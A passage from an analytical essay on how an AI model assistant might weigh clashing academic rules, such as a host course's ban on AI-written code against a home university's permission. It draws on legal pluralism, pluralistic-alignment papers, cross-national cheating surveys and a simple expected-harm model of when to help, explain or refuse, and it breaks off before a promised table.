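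What remains is the disclosed repair, which the host course forbids and the home university allows. The six priority rules give mixed results:

| Priority rule | Whose rule it favours |
|---|---|
| One community | Host course, for the most part |
| A community's own way of settling conflicts | Host course, if the exchange agreement puts students under the host's rules |
| Larger community | Home university |
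| Essential to the environment | Host course |
| Pattern of agreement | Home university, if the classmates' custom counts |
| Precision | Neither |

The first row needs the qualification because the mark will be sent to the home university. But applying the host's ban does the home university no serious harm, so the rule still favours the host. In the fourth row, the nearest thing to an economic environment is the system in which universities accept each other's marks. That system depends on universities being able to set how students must produce the work for each course, and a student who follows the home rules instead undermines the system.

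The host course has the better case overall. The second row could settle the matter, because a home university that has agreed to put its students under the host's rules has already accepted that those rules apply. The third row is weaker than it looks, because the home university, though larger than one course, doesn't understand the purpose of this assignment any better than the course does.

In the custom version, the student reports the ban and says that everyone ignores it. The assistant explains why the function puts 00:10 before 23:50 and leaves the student to write the fix. All three rule-setters accept an explanation. The custom still carries some weight. If the whole class really has stopped following the ban, the lecturer may want to know, and the assistant can offer to help the student ask for a clearer rule.

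In the permission version, the assistant again asks whether the host course allows the repair. Suppose this student misremembers the syllabus and says yes. An assistant that followed only the assessor's rules would only write the repair. One that weighed several sets of rules, and knew that the home university requires disclosure, would also add a one-line comment saying that AI wrote the repair. The comment breaks nobody's rule. The student has still broken the host's ban by mistake, but has hidden nothing from the lecturer.

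In the silent version, the assistant has no rules to weigh, so it repairs the code. It might put the explanation before the repair, so that a student who is allowed only the explanation can stop reading there.

The classmates' rules matter most where the official ones don't cover something. Suppose the course lets students exchange test cases and has no rule about credit, but the class expects people to name whoever wrote each case. If a student asks for help tidying up her file, an assistant that looked only at the syllabus might delete the names as clutter, while one that knew the class's custom would leave them in.

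### Pluralism in AI alignment

AI researchers have their own debate about pluralism, which overlaps only partly with the one among lawyers. It is part of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, and it starts from the problem that people intend different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes several ways for a model to handle this.

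Suppose a student asks whether it is acceptable to hand in code that an AI has repaired. An "Overton pluralistic" model would present the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme.) A "steerable" model would answer from a particular point of view, such as that of a strict lecturer, if asked. A "distributionally pluralistic" model would give each answer as often as some population gives it. If seventy percent of students said yes, the model would answer yes in about seventy percent of conversations.

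That last kind of model could be useful for predicting survey results, but it would be a strange way to decide who gets a repair, because two classmates could send the same request and get different treatment by chance. The Overton model serves the exchange student better, since it might point out that universities disagree and prompt the student to check. But the student also asked for working code, and the assistant must either write the repair or not. The steerable model can follow the host course's view or the classmates' view equally well, so somebody still has to choose between them.

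Sorensen and colleagues write about people's values and perspectives, while legal pluralists study rules that some group can get people to follow. If seventy percent of students think a ban is silly, that is good evidence about their perspective, but it doesn't give them the lecturer's authority to lift the ban.

Joel Leibo and colleagues come closer to Moore in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that people largely act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like theirs, and that communities sustain their norms by sanctioning those who break them. Appropriateness therefore depends on the setting, and a joke that works among friends can be inappropriate in a job interview. On this view, an assistant should learn what suits the setting it is in. But the exchange student's request belongs to two settings at once,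 and the lecturer would punish a repair that the group chat would welcome. OpenAI's new default on social norms has the same problem.

Leibo and another group of colleagues went further in a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They rejected the assumption that people would agree on values if they reasoned well enough, and proposed that communities should be able to adapt AI systems to their own norms, with many centres of governance instead of one. A course that runs its own AI tutor is a small example. The proposal fits less well when one general-purpose assistant serves many communities and doesn't know which community a user belongs to.

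*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. Lecturers and examiners have a stake in what a homework helper does. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's ranking of instructions gives them a formal place, so this proposal would change who writes the rules as well as how a model interprets them.

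### If every norm is law

Legal pluralists have trouble saying where law stops. If a group chat's habits count as law, then a custom that whoever arrives last buys the coffee may count too. Brian Tamanaha has pressed this objection since the 1990s. In *Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, he argues that theories of legal pluralism have been overinclusive from the beginning, and that Berman's global version has the same flaw. He adds that the problem eventually led Griffiths himself to give up the idea of legal pluralism. Griffiths came to prefer "normative pluralism", which doesn't require calling such customs law.

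Moore and Merry had anticipated this difficulty. Merry warned that a broad definition could include every form of social control. Moore thought it reasonable to group all binding rules together to study what makes rules binding. But she wanted to keep track of where a rule comes from and who can enforce it, especially when governments use legislation to change how people live.

Franz von Benda-Beckmann's *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?* disputes that the definition is the main issue and argues that the debate focuses too much on the link between law and the state. Even *Against Legal Pluralism* concedes that scholars gained a great deal when they stopped giving the state privileged attention.

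An assistant needs to know who made a rule, whom it binds, and what happens to people who break it. It doesn't need to decide whether the classmates' custom is law. It can ignore the coffee rule, which has nothing to do with the program.

*Legal Pluralism's Other* makes a different complaint that is harder to dismiss, which is that legal pluralists presume the primacy of state law and hide that presumption behind pluralist language. The exchange example has a similar problem. It listed the lecturer's ban as a "rule" and the classmates' sharing as a "custom", which made the sharing look weaker before any weighing had begun. The tests for consent and deception give reasons for treating the two differently, but a member of the group chat could fairly say that a lecturer would find those reasons more convincing than a student would.

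Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, who draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, have questioned whether anyone can defend hypernorms. The article *The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms* tries to repair the theory by basing hypernorms on discussion among people as well as a hypothetical contract. For coursework, this would mean asking students and lecturers in many countries what counts as deceiving an examiner, which an AI company hasn't done if it just lists its own moral convictions and calls them universal.

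### When tolerance isn't a rule

"Everyone does it" can describe very different classes. In one, nobody will sit with students who refuse to share a fix with a sick classmate, which shows that the class has a rule requiring sharing. In another, students know that some people copy but can't be bothered to object, so there may be no rule at all.

Donaldson and Dunfee's test for a real norm, which is whether most members of a community disapprove of someone who breaks it, helps to tell these classes apart. Nobody in the second class would disapprove of a student who fixed her own bug. She can therefore follow the lecturer's ban without breaking any of her classmates' rules, and the assistant has no conflict to resolve. Under the same test, the classmates' tolerance in the exchange example no longer counts towards a pattern of agreement, and the fifth priority rule no longer favours the home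 university.

By the same test, if well over half of the class ignores the lecturer's ban, it isn't an authentic norm of the class either, however clearly the syllabus states it. A defender of the ban can answer that the relevant community also includes the teaching staff, the examiners and the other universities that accept the marks, most of whom approve of the ban and act on it. But the answer depends heavily on where one draws the community's boundary, and Donaldson and Dunfee leave so much freedom there that a student who wants the repair will count only the group chat, while a lecturer will count the whole university.

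### An AI company as judge

If an assistant weighs the rules of a university in Seoul against those of one in Manchester, it uses a method chosen by a company in San Francisco, which neither university asked to do this. Cover worried about courts that destroy other people's law, but a court at least hears both sides, publishes its reasons and allows appeals. With an assistant, the host lecturer never learns that it considered the ban. If the company's method is biased towards large institutions, or towards whatever the user mentions first, the same bias will affect every student who asks.

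Merry describes how colonial officials in Africa applied customary law unless they found it "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience", and they decided for themselves what was repugnant. A company that respects every local norm except those that violate its hypernorms has given itself a similar power.

A defender can point out that the company has much less power than a colonial empire, because a student who disagrees with its assistant can use another one or write the code herself. The company also can't avoid choosing. If it tells its assistant to follow the user, it has decided against the lecturer, and if it tells the assistant to follow the assessor, it has decided against the class. Weighing the rules at least lets the losing side's rule affect part of the answer, as the home university's rule does when the assistant adds a disclosure comment.

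But a simple instruction to follow the assessor leaves the company less room for judgment than six unranked rules of thumb, and it mostly gives the same answers in the exchange example. The extra discretion is worth having only when the simple instruction gives no answer or a needlessly crude one, as with the joint thesis and the names on the test cases.

The company could also limit its discretion by publishing the priority rules it uses, so that universities can object to them. The assistant could follow Berman's advice and give its reason whenever it sets someone's rule aside. In the custom version, it would say in a sentence or two that it is leaving the repair to the student because the lecturer has banned AI-written code and the classmates can't lift that ban. If the lecturer has dropped the ban, the student would then know to tell the assistant.

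## Do people in different countries disagree about cheating?

Researchers have asked students about cheating for decades, and the results depend a good deal on the question asked. People who want an assistant to follow local customs often assume that students in some countries see little wrong with copying, while those who defend a single standard tend to assume that students everywhere recognize cheating.

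### Four questions a survey can ask

Two countries can differ on one measure of cheating and match on another, because surveys may cover whether people think cheating is wrong, whether they have cheated, or whether they would report a classmate. Suppose a student copied two answers in a chemistry exam because she was about to fail. She thinks copying is wrong and knew the rules forbade it, but she would never report a friend for it. She would look strict in a survey of moral judgments, count as a cheat in a survey of behavior, and look tolerant of cheating in a survey about reporting classmates.

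The case for a single standard depends most on students' moral judgments. If students nearly everywhere think it is wrong to deceive an examiner, a worldwide ban on helping them do it imposes little on anyone. But a long, fixed list of forbidden help is harder to defend if they disagree about whether using AI-written functions is wrong.

When an assistant takes a student's word that something is allowed, it relies on what she believes the rule is (the perceived rule), which may differ from the rule in the syllabus (the written rule).

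If many people admit to cheating, that supports the claim that "everyone does it", but it doesn't show whether anyone thinks cheating is allowed. Similarly, most drivers in a town may speed without thinking that the limit has changed.

Willingness to report cheating is the closest measure of the disapproval that Donaldson and Dunfee look for in a real norm. It is imperfect, because a student may strongly disapprove of copying and still despise informers.

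### Surveys from before ChatGPT

In *Tolerance of Cheating*, Magnus, Polterovich and colleagues (2002) asked students in Russia, the Netherlands, Israel and the United States for their opinion of a situation in which student A copies from student B in an exam with B's consent, and student C reports this to the department. They deliberately didn't ask whether the respondents had cheated themselves. The respondents judged all three students, so they could condemn the copying and still dislike C for reporting it. Attitudes differed considerably between the countries, and students in both Moscow and the Russian provinces were more tolerant of cheating than American students were.

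In the 2000s, Teixeira and Rocha surveyed 7,213 economics and business undergraduates at 42 universities in 21 countries for *A cross-country evaluation of cheating in academia*. About 62% admitted copying in exams. Compared with students in Southern Europe, those in the Nordic countries and in the group made up of the United States and the British Isles were less likely to copy, while those in Western Europe, and especially Eastern Europe, were more likely to.

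Students in the two African countries were also less likely to copy than Southern Europeans, which surprised Teixeira and Rocha. Their sample included no East Asian countries, so it provides no evidence about the region people mention most often in arguments about culture and copying.

Teixeira and Rocha also found that countries with more copying tended to have more corruption in business. Students may learn from the adults around them that they don't have to follow rules. But weak enforcement could cause both the copying and the corruption even if people's values were the same in every country, because people who expect no punishment may copy in exams and take bribes at work while thinking both are wrong.

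*Academic Dishonesty in the Middle East* (McCabe, Feghali and Abdallah, 2008) compared 12,793 undergraduates on seven American campuses with 1,317 on three campuses in Lebanon. The Lebanese students reported more dishonesty, but the study also added to the evidence that students' decisions depend strongly on what they think their peers are doing. A Lebanese student who cheats because she believes all her classmates do may have the same values as an American who doesn't cheat, and simply have different classmates.

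*Academic Misconduct among Business Students* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 345 business students at a university in the south-eastern United States and 164 at one in the United Arab Emirates. Across the whole sample, 71% admitted some misconduct in a recent year. The students in the Emirates were significantly less likely to regard various kinds of misconduct as serious cheating. This is a disagreement about how bad the acts were, not about whether anyone had forbidden them.

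### What students thought of Alice

These surveys are mostly about copying from other people. Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, asked students about AI. They wrote eight short stories about Alice, a student in an introductory programming course who uses an AI tool on an assignment, and told the students nothing about the course's rules. After each story, students rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that Alice had acted unethically and that what she did would break the rules at their own institution.

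In autumn 2024, 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough in Canada and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea completed the survey and agreed to the use of their answers. The Canadian students gave an average rating of 2.6 to the statement that Alice acted unethically, and the Korean students gave it 1.78. For the statement that she broke the rules, the averages were 2.81 in Canada and 1.80 in South Korea.

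All four averages are below 3, the middle of the scale. On the whole, the Canadian students leaned slightly towards excusing Alice, while the Korean students leaned firmly that way.

The next table shows the gap between the two groups for each story as an effect size, which runs from 0 (no difference) towards 1. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. The Canadian students were harsher in every case.

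| What Alice does | Gap on "unethical" | Gap on "against the rules" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has AI write the whole program, reads it, then writes her own | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2. Copies the AI's program, then rewrites it one function at a time | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 3. Has AI write one function, reads it, then writes her own | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 4. Has AI write one function and copies five lines of it | 0.29 | 0.35 |
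| 5. Pastes in a faulty function and copies back the working version | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 6. Pastes in a faulty function, learns from the AI's version, then fixes her own | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 7. Has AI check solutions she found online, then copies the right one | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 8. Has AI check solutions she found online, then tries to write her own | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Fifteen of these sixteen differences are statistically significant. The exception is the difference over whether it was unethical for Alice to read an AI-written program and then write her own.

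Harrington and colleagues varied the stories by how much AI-written code Alice submits, how well she understands it, and how early in her work she uses the tool. All three affected the ratings, but the amount of code mattered by far the most. Students at both universities judged Alice more harshly when she submitted a lot of it, so they largely agreed about what makes AI help worse, though not about how bad it was. The gap between the two groups was widest in stories 4, 5 and 7, where Alice submits the most AI-written code.

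The result for understanding is less reliable. Harrington and colleagues classify story 5 as showing high understanding, although Alice asks for a working version of her function and copies it in. Their codebook lists copying and pasting with superficial changes as a sign of low understanding. Students may therefore care more than the analysis suggests about whether Alice learned something.

### Why the gap in perceived rules matters

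The two groups differed more about the rules than about ethics. The gap between their averages was about 1 point for rules and 0.8 for ethics, and it was wider for rules in seven of the eight stories.

Different values could lead Canadians and Koreans to disagree about whether an act is wrong, but they don't easily explain a disagreement about whether a university forbids it, which is a question of fact. At the time, neither university had a clear institution-wide mandate on AI. Both left the decision to instructors, and Harrington and colleagues describe the two universities' policies as identical.

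Students may have filled the gap in the written rules with their own moral views. Those who thought Alice had acted unethically were very likely to think she had also broken a rule (the correlation was above 0.8). Harrington and colleagues favour this explanation and cite earlier work suggesting that students without an explicit policy assume the institution shares their own standards. But students' beliefs about the rules could also have shaped their moral views. A first-year student who has sat through three warnings about academic misconduct may conclude that Alice broke the rules and therefore did something wrong.

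Or the students may have been describing their experience accurately. Where each instructor sets the rules, whether Alice broke "the rules in my institution" depends on the course. Students will say no if their last four lecturers encouraged AI, and yes if their lecturers banned it. The gap would then reflect which courses the students had taken.

Students are often unsure about long-standing rules, such as those on plagiarism. The University Post, a newspaper at the University of Copenhagen, reported on a plagiarism survey of 1,639 bachelor's students in Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Switzerland. Students in all seven countries were uncertain which rules applied. Almost half had been unsure how to cite correctly, and many gave wrong answers about specific examples.

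This weakens the case for trusting users even on facts, but a student's sincere report that her university allows AI-written code is still evidence, and usually the only evidence an assistant has. Her report is weaker evidence when the university has no clear policy, because she may be giving her own opinion of what a reasonable university would allow.

For a legal pluralist, a student's mistaken belief about a lecturer's rule shouldn't count as a rival rule. A student who hands in an AI-written function because she thinks the lecturer permits it may well stop once somebody shows her the syllabus. A student whose group chat considers sharing a duty won't stop, because she already knows about the ban. A survey can't distinguish these two students if it records only whether they think an act is allowed.

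### Two universities are not two countries

Harrington and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's limits. They surveyed one university in each country, and 48 students in South Korea and 262 people at one Toronto campus can't represent their countries. Because they didn't survey a second Canadian university, we don't know whether it would have differed from the first by as much as the Korean one did.

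The courses differed too. The Canadian students, mostly in their first two years, were taking introductory programming as an elective outside their main subject. The Korean students, mostly in their third and fourth years, were taking courses on databases, language processing, and the ethical and social impact of data. A data science student who expects to use AI tools at work may see Alice's request as routine, while a beginner in a course meant to teach students to write functions has more reason to object.

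Harrington and colleagues tested whether the year of study explained the results and found no significant effect, which is somewhat reassuring. But few of the Canadians were far into their degrees and few of the Koreans were near the start, so it is hard to separate the effect of year from the effect of university. The test also can't correct for the subject of the course.

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, as Harrington and colleagues warn. If Canadian students choose the middle option when they aren't sure, their average moves towards 3, and they look stricter than students who choose "disagree" when equally unsure. The survey allows a partial check because it also asked whether AI tools harm academic integrity and learning. The two groups answered those questions very similarly, though the Canadians chose the neutral option more often. If the Korean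 students tended to disagree with most statements, they should have disagreed more there too. Differences in how students use the scale therefore probably don't explain the whole gap over Alice, but they could affect its size.

Finally, what students say about Alice isn't necessarily what they do at midnight with a program that won't run.

### Larger surveys of AI use

For *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT*, Ravšelj, Keržič and colleagues (2025) surveyed 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories between October 2023 and February 2024. About 71% had used ChatGPT, and only they answered the questions about it. Their average agreement that ChatGPT could encourage cheating was 3.15 on a five-point scale, close to neutral.

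The survey is less global than the number of countries suggests. Researchers recruited the students who were easiest to reach, in classrooms and through university announcements. Ecuador, Spain, Mexico and Italy each supplied more than a thousand responses, while 72 countries supplied fewer than 200 each. Only 140 students came from low-income countries.

Ravšelj and colleagues compared groups of countries by income. Students in high-income countries were the least likely to say they would report a colleague's unethical use of ChatGPT to a teacher (29%) and the least likely to support university guidelines on it (49%). Teixeira and Rocha had found relatively little exam copying in the Nordic countries, the United States and the British Isles, all of which are rich. The two surveys asked different students about different acts, but together they suggest that students who copy less aren't necessarily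 more willing to report one another.

*The Robots are Here* (Prather, Denny and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 171 computing students and 57 instructors from 20 countries in total. Over a third of the students lived in New Zealand and nearly half of the instructors in the United States, so most countries had only a handful of respondents, too few to compare countries reliably. The survey is still useful because it asked instructors, who make most course rules, what they considered unethical.

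Nearly all of these instructors objected to a student generating an entire assignment without understanding the code. When the student fully understands it, about half called the practice unethical. They generally accepted using AI to debug code or write particular parts of an assignment, so most would probably let the exchange student use it to repair the timetable function, although the host lecturer in the example doesn't. About half of the instructors also believed that many or almost all of their own students were using AI tools unethically.

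The students in this survey had mixed views on whether their university's AI policies were clear, and most instructors thought they were unclear. Prather and colleagues warn that students may follow implied policies instead of explicit ones, which may have happened in Toronto and Seoul.

More recent work supports the idea that the rules closest to students matter most. Dagtekin and Erkalkan (2026), in *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI*, reviewed 16 publications from 2022 to March 2026. In one survey they describe, which covered 76 countries, most people knew about AI tools but differed considerably over whether using them for academic work was legitimate. They also report a finding that classroom policies influence students more than a university's general policy does. They chose their sources by relevance and didn't search systematically, so their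 review is more useful for learning what the current explanations are than for judging how strong each one is.

### Hofstede's dimensions

Researchers who find a gap between countries often explain it with the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Around 1970 he analysed questionnaires from employees of the computer company IBM in dozens of countries and used them to give each country scores on several "dimensions" of culture. Three of them come up constantly in research on cheating:

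- Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequal. Harrington and colleagues suggest that students in a high-scoring country wait for the teacher to say what isn't allowed, and may assume that anything else is fine.
- Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is how far people think of themselves as individuals instead of as members of a group. Students in a collectivist country might see AI as a shared resource, and care less about who wrote what.
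- Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguity. Where it is high, students are supposed to find AI tools risky and possibly dishonest.

South Korea scores higher than Canada on power distance and is more collectivist. Both differences suggest that Korean students would be more lenient, and Harrington and colleagues found that they were. But they also class South Korea as high in uncertainty avoidance, and cite research linking it to a stricter view of AI. By that reasoning, the Korean students should have judged Alice more harshly than the Canadians did. Harrington and colleagues still list uncertainty avoidance among the cultural factors their results confirm.

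When a study compares only two countries on several cultural dimensions, some dimension will fit almost any result. If the Korean students had been stricter, Harrington and colleagues could have explained it by uncertainty avoidance. They also never measured the values of the students they surveyed, but assumed that national scores applied to them.

Collectivism doesn't easily explain how people judge Alice. In much of the older research, students in collectivist countries defended cheating as a way of helping a friend. In one study that Harrington and colleagues describe, students in Bahrain saw cheating as helping, while students in New Zealand saw it as a hindrance to their own development. Alice uses a chatbot alone and helps nobody, so loyalty to classmates gives people no reason to excuse her.

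Other comparisons don't fit the idea that students in collectivist countries are more accepting of cheating. Harrington and colleagues report that students in Serbia, which they treat as a collectivist country, were cautious about AI tools, while students in individualist Austria embraced them. Hofstede generally rates African countries as collectivist, but the African students in Teixeira and Rocha's study copied less than the Southern Europeans.

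Brendan McSweeney attacked the scores in a 2002 article that called Hofstede's model "a triumph of faith". He pointed out that the IBM surveys had fewer than 200 respondents in 15 of the 40 countries Hofstede first analysed, and that one of the two survey rounds in Pakistan covered 37 people. He also objected that employees of one American company, many of them in sales and engineering, are a strange basis for describing a nation. He argued that Hofstede assumed each nation has a uniform culture instead of showing that it does.

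Hofstede replied that using a single company was a strength because the employees had similar jobs, so differences between them were likely to come from their nationality. He added that later surveys of other groups had found similar patterns, and that nations are often the only units with available data.

The reply gives some support for comparing national averages, but it doesn't help explain why a particular student excuses Alice. Hofstede himself warned against using country scores to describe individuals.

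Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring values person by person. *Cultural and psychological variables predicting academic dishonesty* did so with 2,586 people in Pakistan, Israel, Italy, India, the United States, Peru, Romania, Ghana and Poland. Its questionnaires covered dishonesty, distress, perfectionism, self-control and how independent of others people considered themselves. One model of how these factors are related fitted the data in six countries, but not in Italy, India or Peru. The six include Pakistan and Ghana as well as the United States, so the split doesn't match the divide between East and West, or between collectivists and individualists.

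### Training, language and stereotypes

Teachers of English argued about a similar question long before chatbots could write essays. In "Borrowing Others' Words" (1996), the linguist Alastair Pennycook described asking students in China to write about a famous person. One handed in a short biography of Abraham Lincoln that he had memorised from a textbook. Pennycook could not conclude that this was simply dishonest. He argued that the idea of individuals owning their words is fairly recent even in the West, and that memorising texts is respected in Chinese education.

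Colin Sowden developed the cultural explanation in a 2005 *ELT Journal* article on students who go abroad to study. He argued that the habits they bring, such as respect for authoritative texts and for agreement within the group, can clash with Western rules on plagiarism. Dilin Liu answered him in the same issue. Liu, who had been educated in China, denied that Chinese teachers find plagiarism acceptable and pointed to Chinese writing manuals that condemn it. He also argued that memorising a good essay to learn from it is different from passing it off as one's own. He thought students copied mainly because they lacked the English and the practice to write what their courses demanded.

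Liu's explanation fits the Carnegie Mellon student who used DeepL, whose trouble was his English and not an unusual theory of authorship.

The law teacher Diana Simon agreed with Liu in a 2019 article, "Cross-Cultural Differences in Plagiarism: Fact or Fiction?" As Harrington and colleagues summarise it, she argued that misconduct often comes from language barriers, poor institutional support and too little training in academic writing, rather than from inherent cultural values. Some of the evidence for a cultural explanation can also support her argument. For example, according to research cited by Harrington and colleagues, Chinese education has tolerated plagiarism more, often because institutions provide little training in citation.

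China is strict about cheating on its college entrance exam, so Chinese culture is probably not relaxed about cheating in general, though Chinese schools may teach less about citing sources.

If a student's attitudes to cheating come from deep cultural values, they should change only slowly when she moves to a university in another country. If they come from training and incentives, a writing course, a clear syllabus and classmates who do their own work should make a difference within a term or two. None of the surveys here followed students from one country to another, so they can't show which explanation is right. McCabe and colleagues found that peers have a strong influence, which is at least some evidence for the second explanation, because a student who moves gets new peers.

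Culture still has an effect, partly through peers, teachers and incentives. The Russian students who tolerated copying had presumably learned that attitude from somebody, and it would have been real even if it came from underpaid invigilators and pointless exams. The critics' more modest point is that researchers often use "culture" to mean whatever they didn't measure. Blaming culture also does harm that blaming training doesn't, because a lecturer who believes that students from one country are inclined to plagiarise will look harder at their work and find more plagiarism.

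### Differences within a country

If students in the same country also disagree, the average gap between countries is a poor guide to what a particular student thinks. Harrington and colleagues don't report how much of the variation lies between the two universities they compared, but their test results allow a rough calculation. The share was about 17% for how students ranked on the ethics of Alice's behaviour and about 18% for the rules. If the two groups had been the same size, these shares would have been between a quarter and a third, and most of the variation would still have been among students at the same university. The gap between the universities is still large by the standards of attitude surveys.

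Ravšelj and colleagues found that a student's field of study can matter more than where she lives. The largest gap in their questionnaire, 0.84 points on a five-point scale, was between students of applied science and social science, over how often they used ChatGPT for help with coding. The largest gap between income regions was 0.71 points, over whether ChatGPT is easier to interact with than colleagues. Neither question is about cheating, and the coding gap is unsurprising because engineers write more code than sociologists.

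Students in different fields differed less on the questions closer to cheating. Arts and humanities students were the most likely to think that ChatGPT should be subject to university guidelines, with 57% agreeing, compared with about half of applied science students. Students in the arts and social sciences also worried slightly more about cheating and plagiarism than those in the sciences, by about 0.15 points. About 45% of students in cities and suburbs had that worry, compared with about 40% in rural areas.

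The difference between subjects matters to Alice because the Korean students were on data science courses and the Canadians came from a mixture of disciplines. Some of the gap between Toronto and Seoul may therefore be a gap between data scientists and everyone else. Subject is unlikely to explain all of it, though, since the difference between subjects was 0.15 points, far less than the 0.8 between the two cities, even allowing for the different questions.

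Instructors also disagree among themselves. Prather and colleagues found that a small group of computing teachers, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, split almost evenly over whether students may use AI-generated code they fully understand. A student could probably find both opinions within one department.

Suppose the exchange student has come from Sungkyunkwan to Toronto. Story 5, in which Alice pastes in a faulty function and copies back the repair, is almost exactly the timetable request, and it produced the widest gap over what the rules allow. A student who tells the assistant that the rules permit the repair may be sincere and still be wrong about the new course. But a classmate who grew up in Toronto might make the same mistake, and plenty of Korean students would check the syllabus first. Knowing the user's nationality helps the assistant guess slightly better what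 the user believes, but not what the lecturer has decided.

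## Can an assistant tell which rule applies, and does it act on it?

The exchange student's lecturer bans AI-written code, but an assistant can take the ban into account only if something in the conversation indicates it. Most conversations contain very little information about the rules.

### What students' requests look like

In April 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of how university students use Claude. *Empowering Educators* (Peters, 2025) puts its size at more than 574,000 anonymised conversations. Anthropic sorted them by what the student wanted (a solved problem or a finished piece of content) and how the student worked (through back-and-forth or by asking only for the result). The four combinations were about equally common. *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), an economics teacher's blog post, quotes the report as calling about 47% of the conversations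 "direct", meaning the student wanted an answer or text with minimal engagement.

That figure doesn't measure cheating, because direct conversations also include questions about what a concept means and requests for study guides. Anthropic did find some of them worrying, such as those in which students asked for answers to multiple-choice questions on machine learning. But those questions would look the same whether they came from a graded test or a textbook's practice quiz. Some students asked Claude to rewrite a text so that plagiarism software wouldn't flag it. That request is stronger evidence of cheating, though a student who fears a false accusation might make it too.

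Anthropic couldn't be sure who was asking, either. It took accounts with university email addresses and used a model to select the ones that seemed to belong to students. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, wonders whether the sample included a fair number of teachers, because some of the requests look like teaching tasks. Teachers certainly use Claude, since Anthropic later analysed about 74,000 conversations that university staff had with it. The sample also leaned heavily towards computer science. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that computer science students made up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of American students.

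A more recent study, *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026), examined 500 conversations between students and AI tools turn by turn. A hundred came from a computing course that encouraged students to use an AI assistant for all their coursework, and in 92 of those the student mainly wanted answers. Someone who read these conversations without knowing the course's policy might think most of the class was cheating.

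Kobler and colleagues also tried to detect automatically whether a conversation was about an assignment. One of their tools let medical science students practise with past exam questions. Automated analysis flagged 72% of the conversations with it as assignment-related, while human raters found only 7%. The models also missed pasted assignment text that people spotted easily. The human raters were two of the researchers, so their ratings aren't a perfect standard, but a gap of 65 percentage points is too large for that to explain.

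A student's purpose can also change during a session. For *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), two coders sorted 80 chatbot sessions from a mathematics course by whether the student wanted help or an answer, and a student could start with one and end with the other. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) says that a single exchange may serve academic, emotional and logistical needs at once. For example, a student who writes "I don't get this, can you just do it" at midnight probably has all three needs.

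### Three guesses about one function

Let *p* be the chance that the help will break the applicable rule. For coursework, the assistant estimates three probabilities: that the work is graded, that the rule forbids this kind of help, and that the student will hand in what the assistant writes. Multiplying them gives *p*, provided each estimate assumes the earlier conditions hold.

In the silent version of the exchange example, the student pastes in the timetable function and says nothing else. The numbers here are invented. Most people who paste in a broken function aren't doing graded work, so suppose one in eight is. Suppose half of the relevant courses forbid an AI-written repair, and 80% of the students on those courses would hand it in anyway. Then *p* is 0.125 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.05.

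If the student also pastes the heading "Assignment 3, 20 marks", the work is almost certainly graded. This raises *p* to 0.4, with the other two guesses unchanged. In the custom version, the student says that the course forbids the repair and that everyone uses AI anyway. That settles the first two guesses and makes the third easy, so a *p* of about 0.95 seems right.

These numbers are not yet available from real data. Times Higher Education's *'Near universal' student AI use leading to 'polarised views'* reports that 12% of British undergraduates say they put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. That figure is a share of students, not of requests, and it includes some who had permission.

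A course's own assistant has to guess much less. The platform described in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) compares each question with the course's stored homework and gives hints when it finds a match.

The calculation also works only if someone has decided which rule is "applicable". A disclosed repair breaks the host course's rule but not the home university's, so *p* depends on whose rule counts, which better guessing can't determine.

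### When refusing does less harm than helping

Suppose that helping does harm *H* if the help breaks the rule and no harm if it doesn't. Refusing does harm *R* if the help would have been legitimate, since a user then goes without it for no reason, and no harm otherwise. The expected harm of helping is *p* × *H*, and the expected harm of refusing is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Refusing is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

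If *H* is three times *R*, the threshold is 0.25. The assistant should then repair the function for the silent student (0.05) and refuse the one who pasted the assignment heading (0.4).

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a breach does half as much harm as a needless refusal, the assistant should help until *p* reaches two thirds. For the nursing student's test on drug doses, *H* might be 19 times *R*, which would lower the threshold to 0.05. The actual size of these harms is a separate question, and so is whether a refusal prevents the breach. If the student goes to another assistant, the refusal achieves less and the threshold should be higher.

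Refusing outright is also crude when the assistant could explain the bug and leave the fix to the student. Suppose a user who was entitled to the repair loses 0.4 *R* by getting only an explanation, which is worth something but less than working code. Explaining the bug breaks no rule in the host course. The same reasoning then gives a threshold of 0.4 / (0.4 + 3), or about 0.12, so an assistant should switch from writing the repair to explaining the bug well before it should refuse altogether.

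### What a clarifying question adds

The assistant could ask the user instead of guessing: "Does your course allow AI to write code for this assignment?" Suppose the question annoys every user, a harm equal to a tenth of *R*, and the assistant repairs the code if the answer is yes and refuses if it is no.

The table gives the total harm for 100 requests, counting one needless refusal as 1 and one breach as 3. In the last column, half of the users whose course forbids the repair say it is allowed, and a tenth of the users who have permission say they don't.

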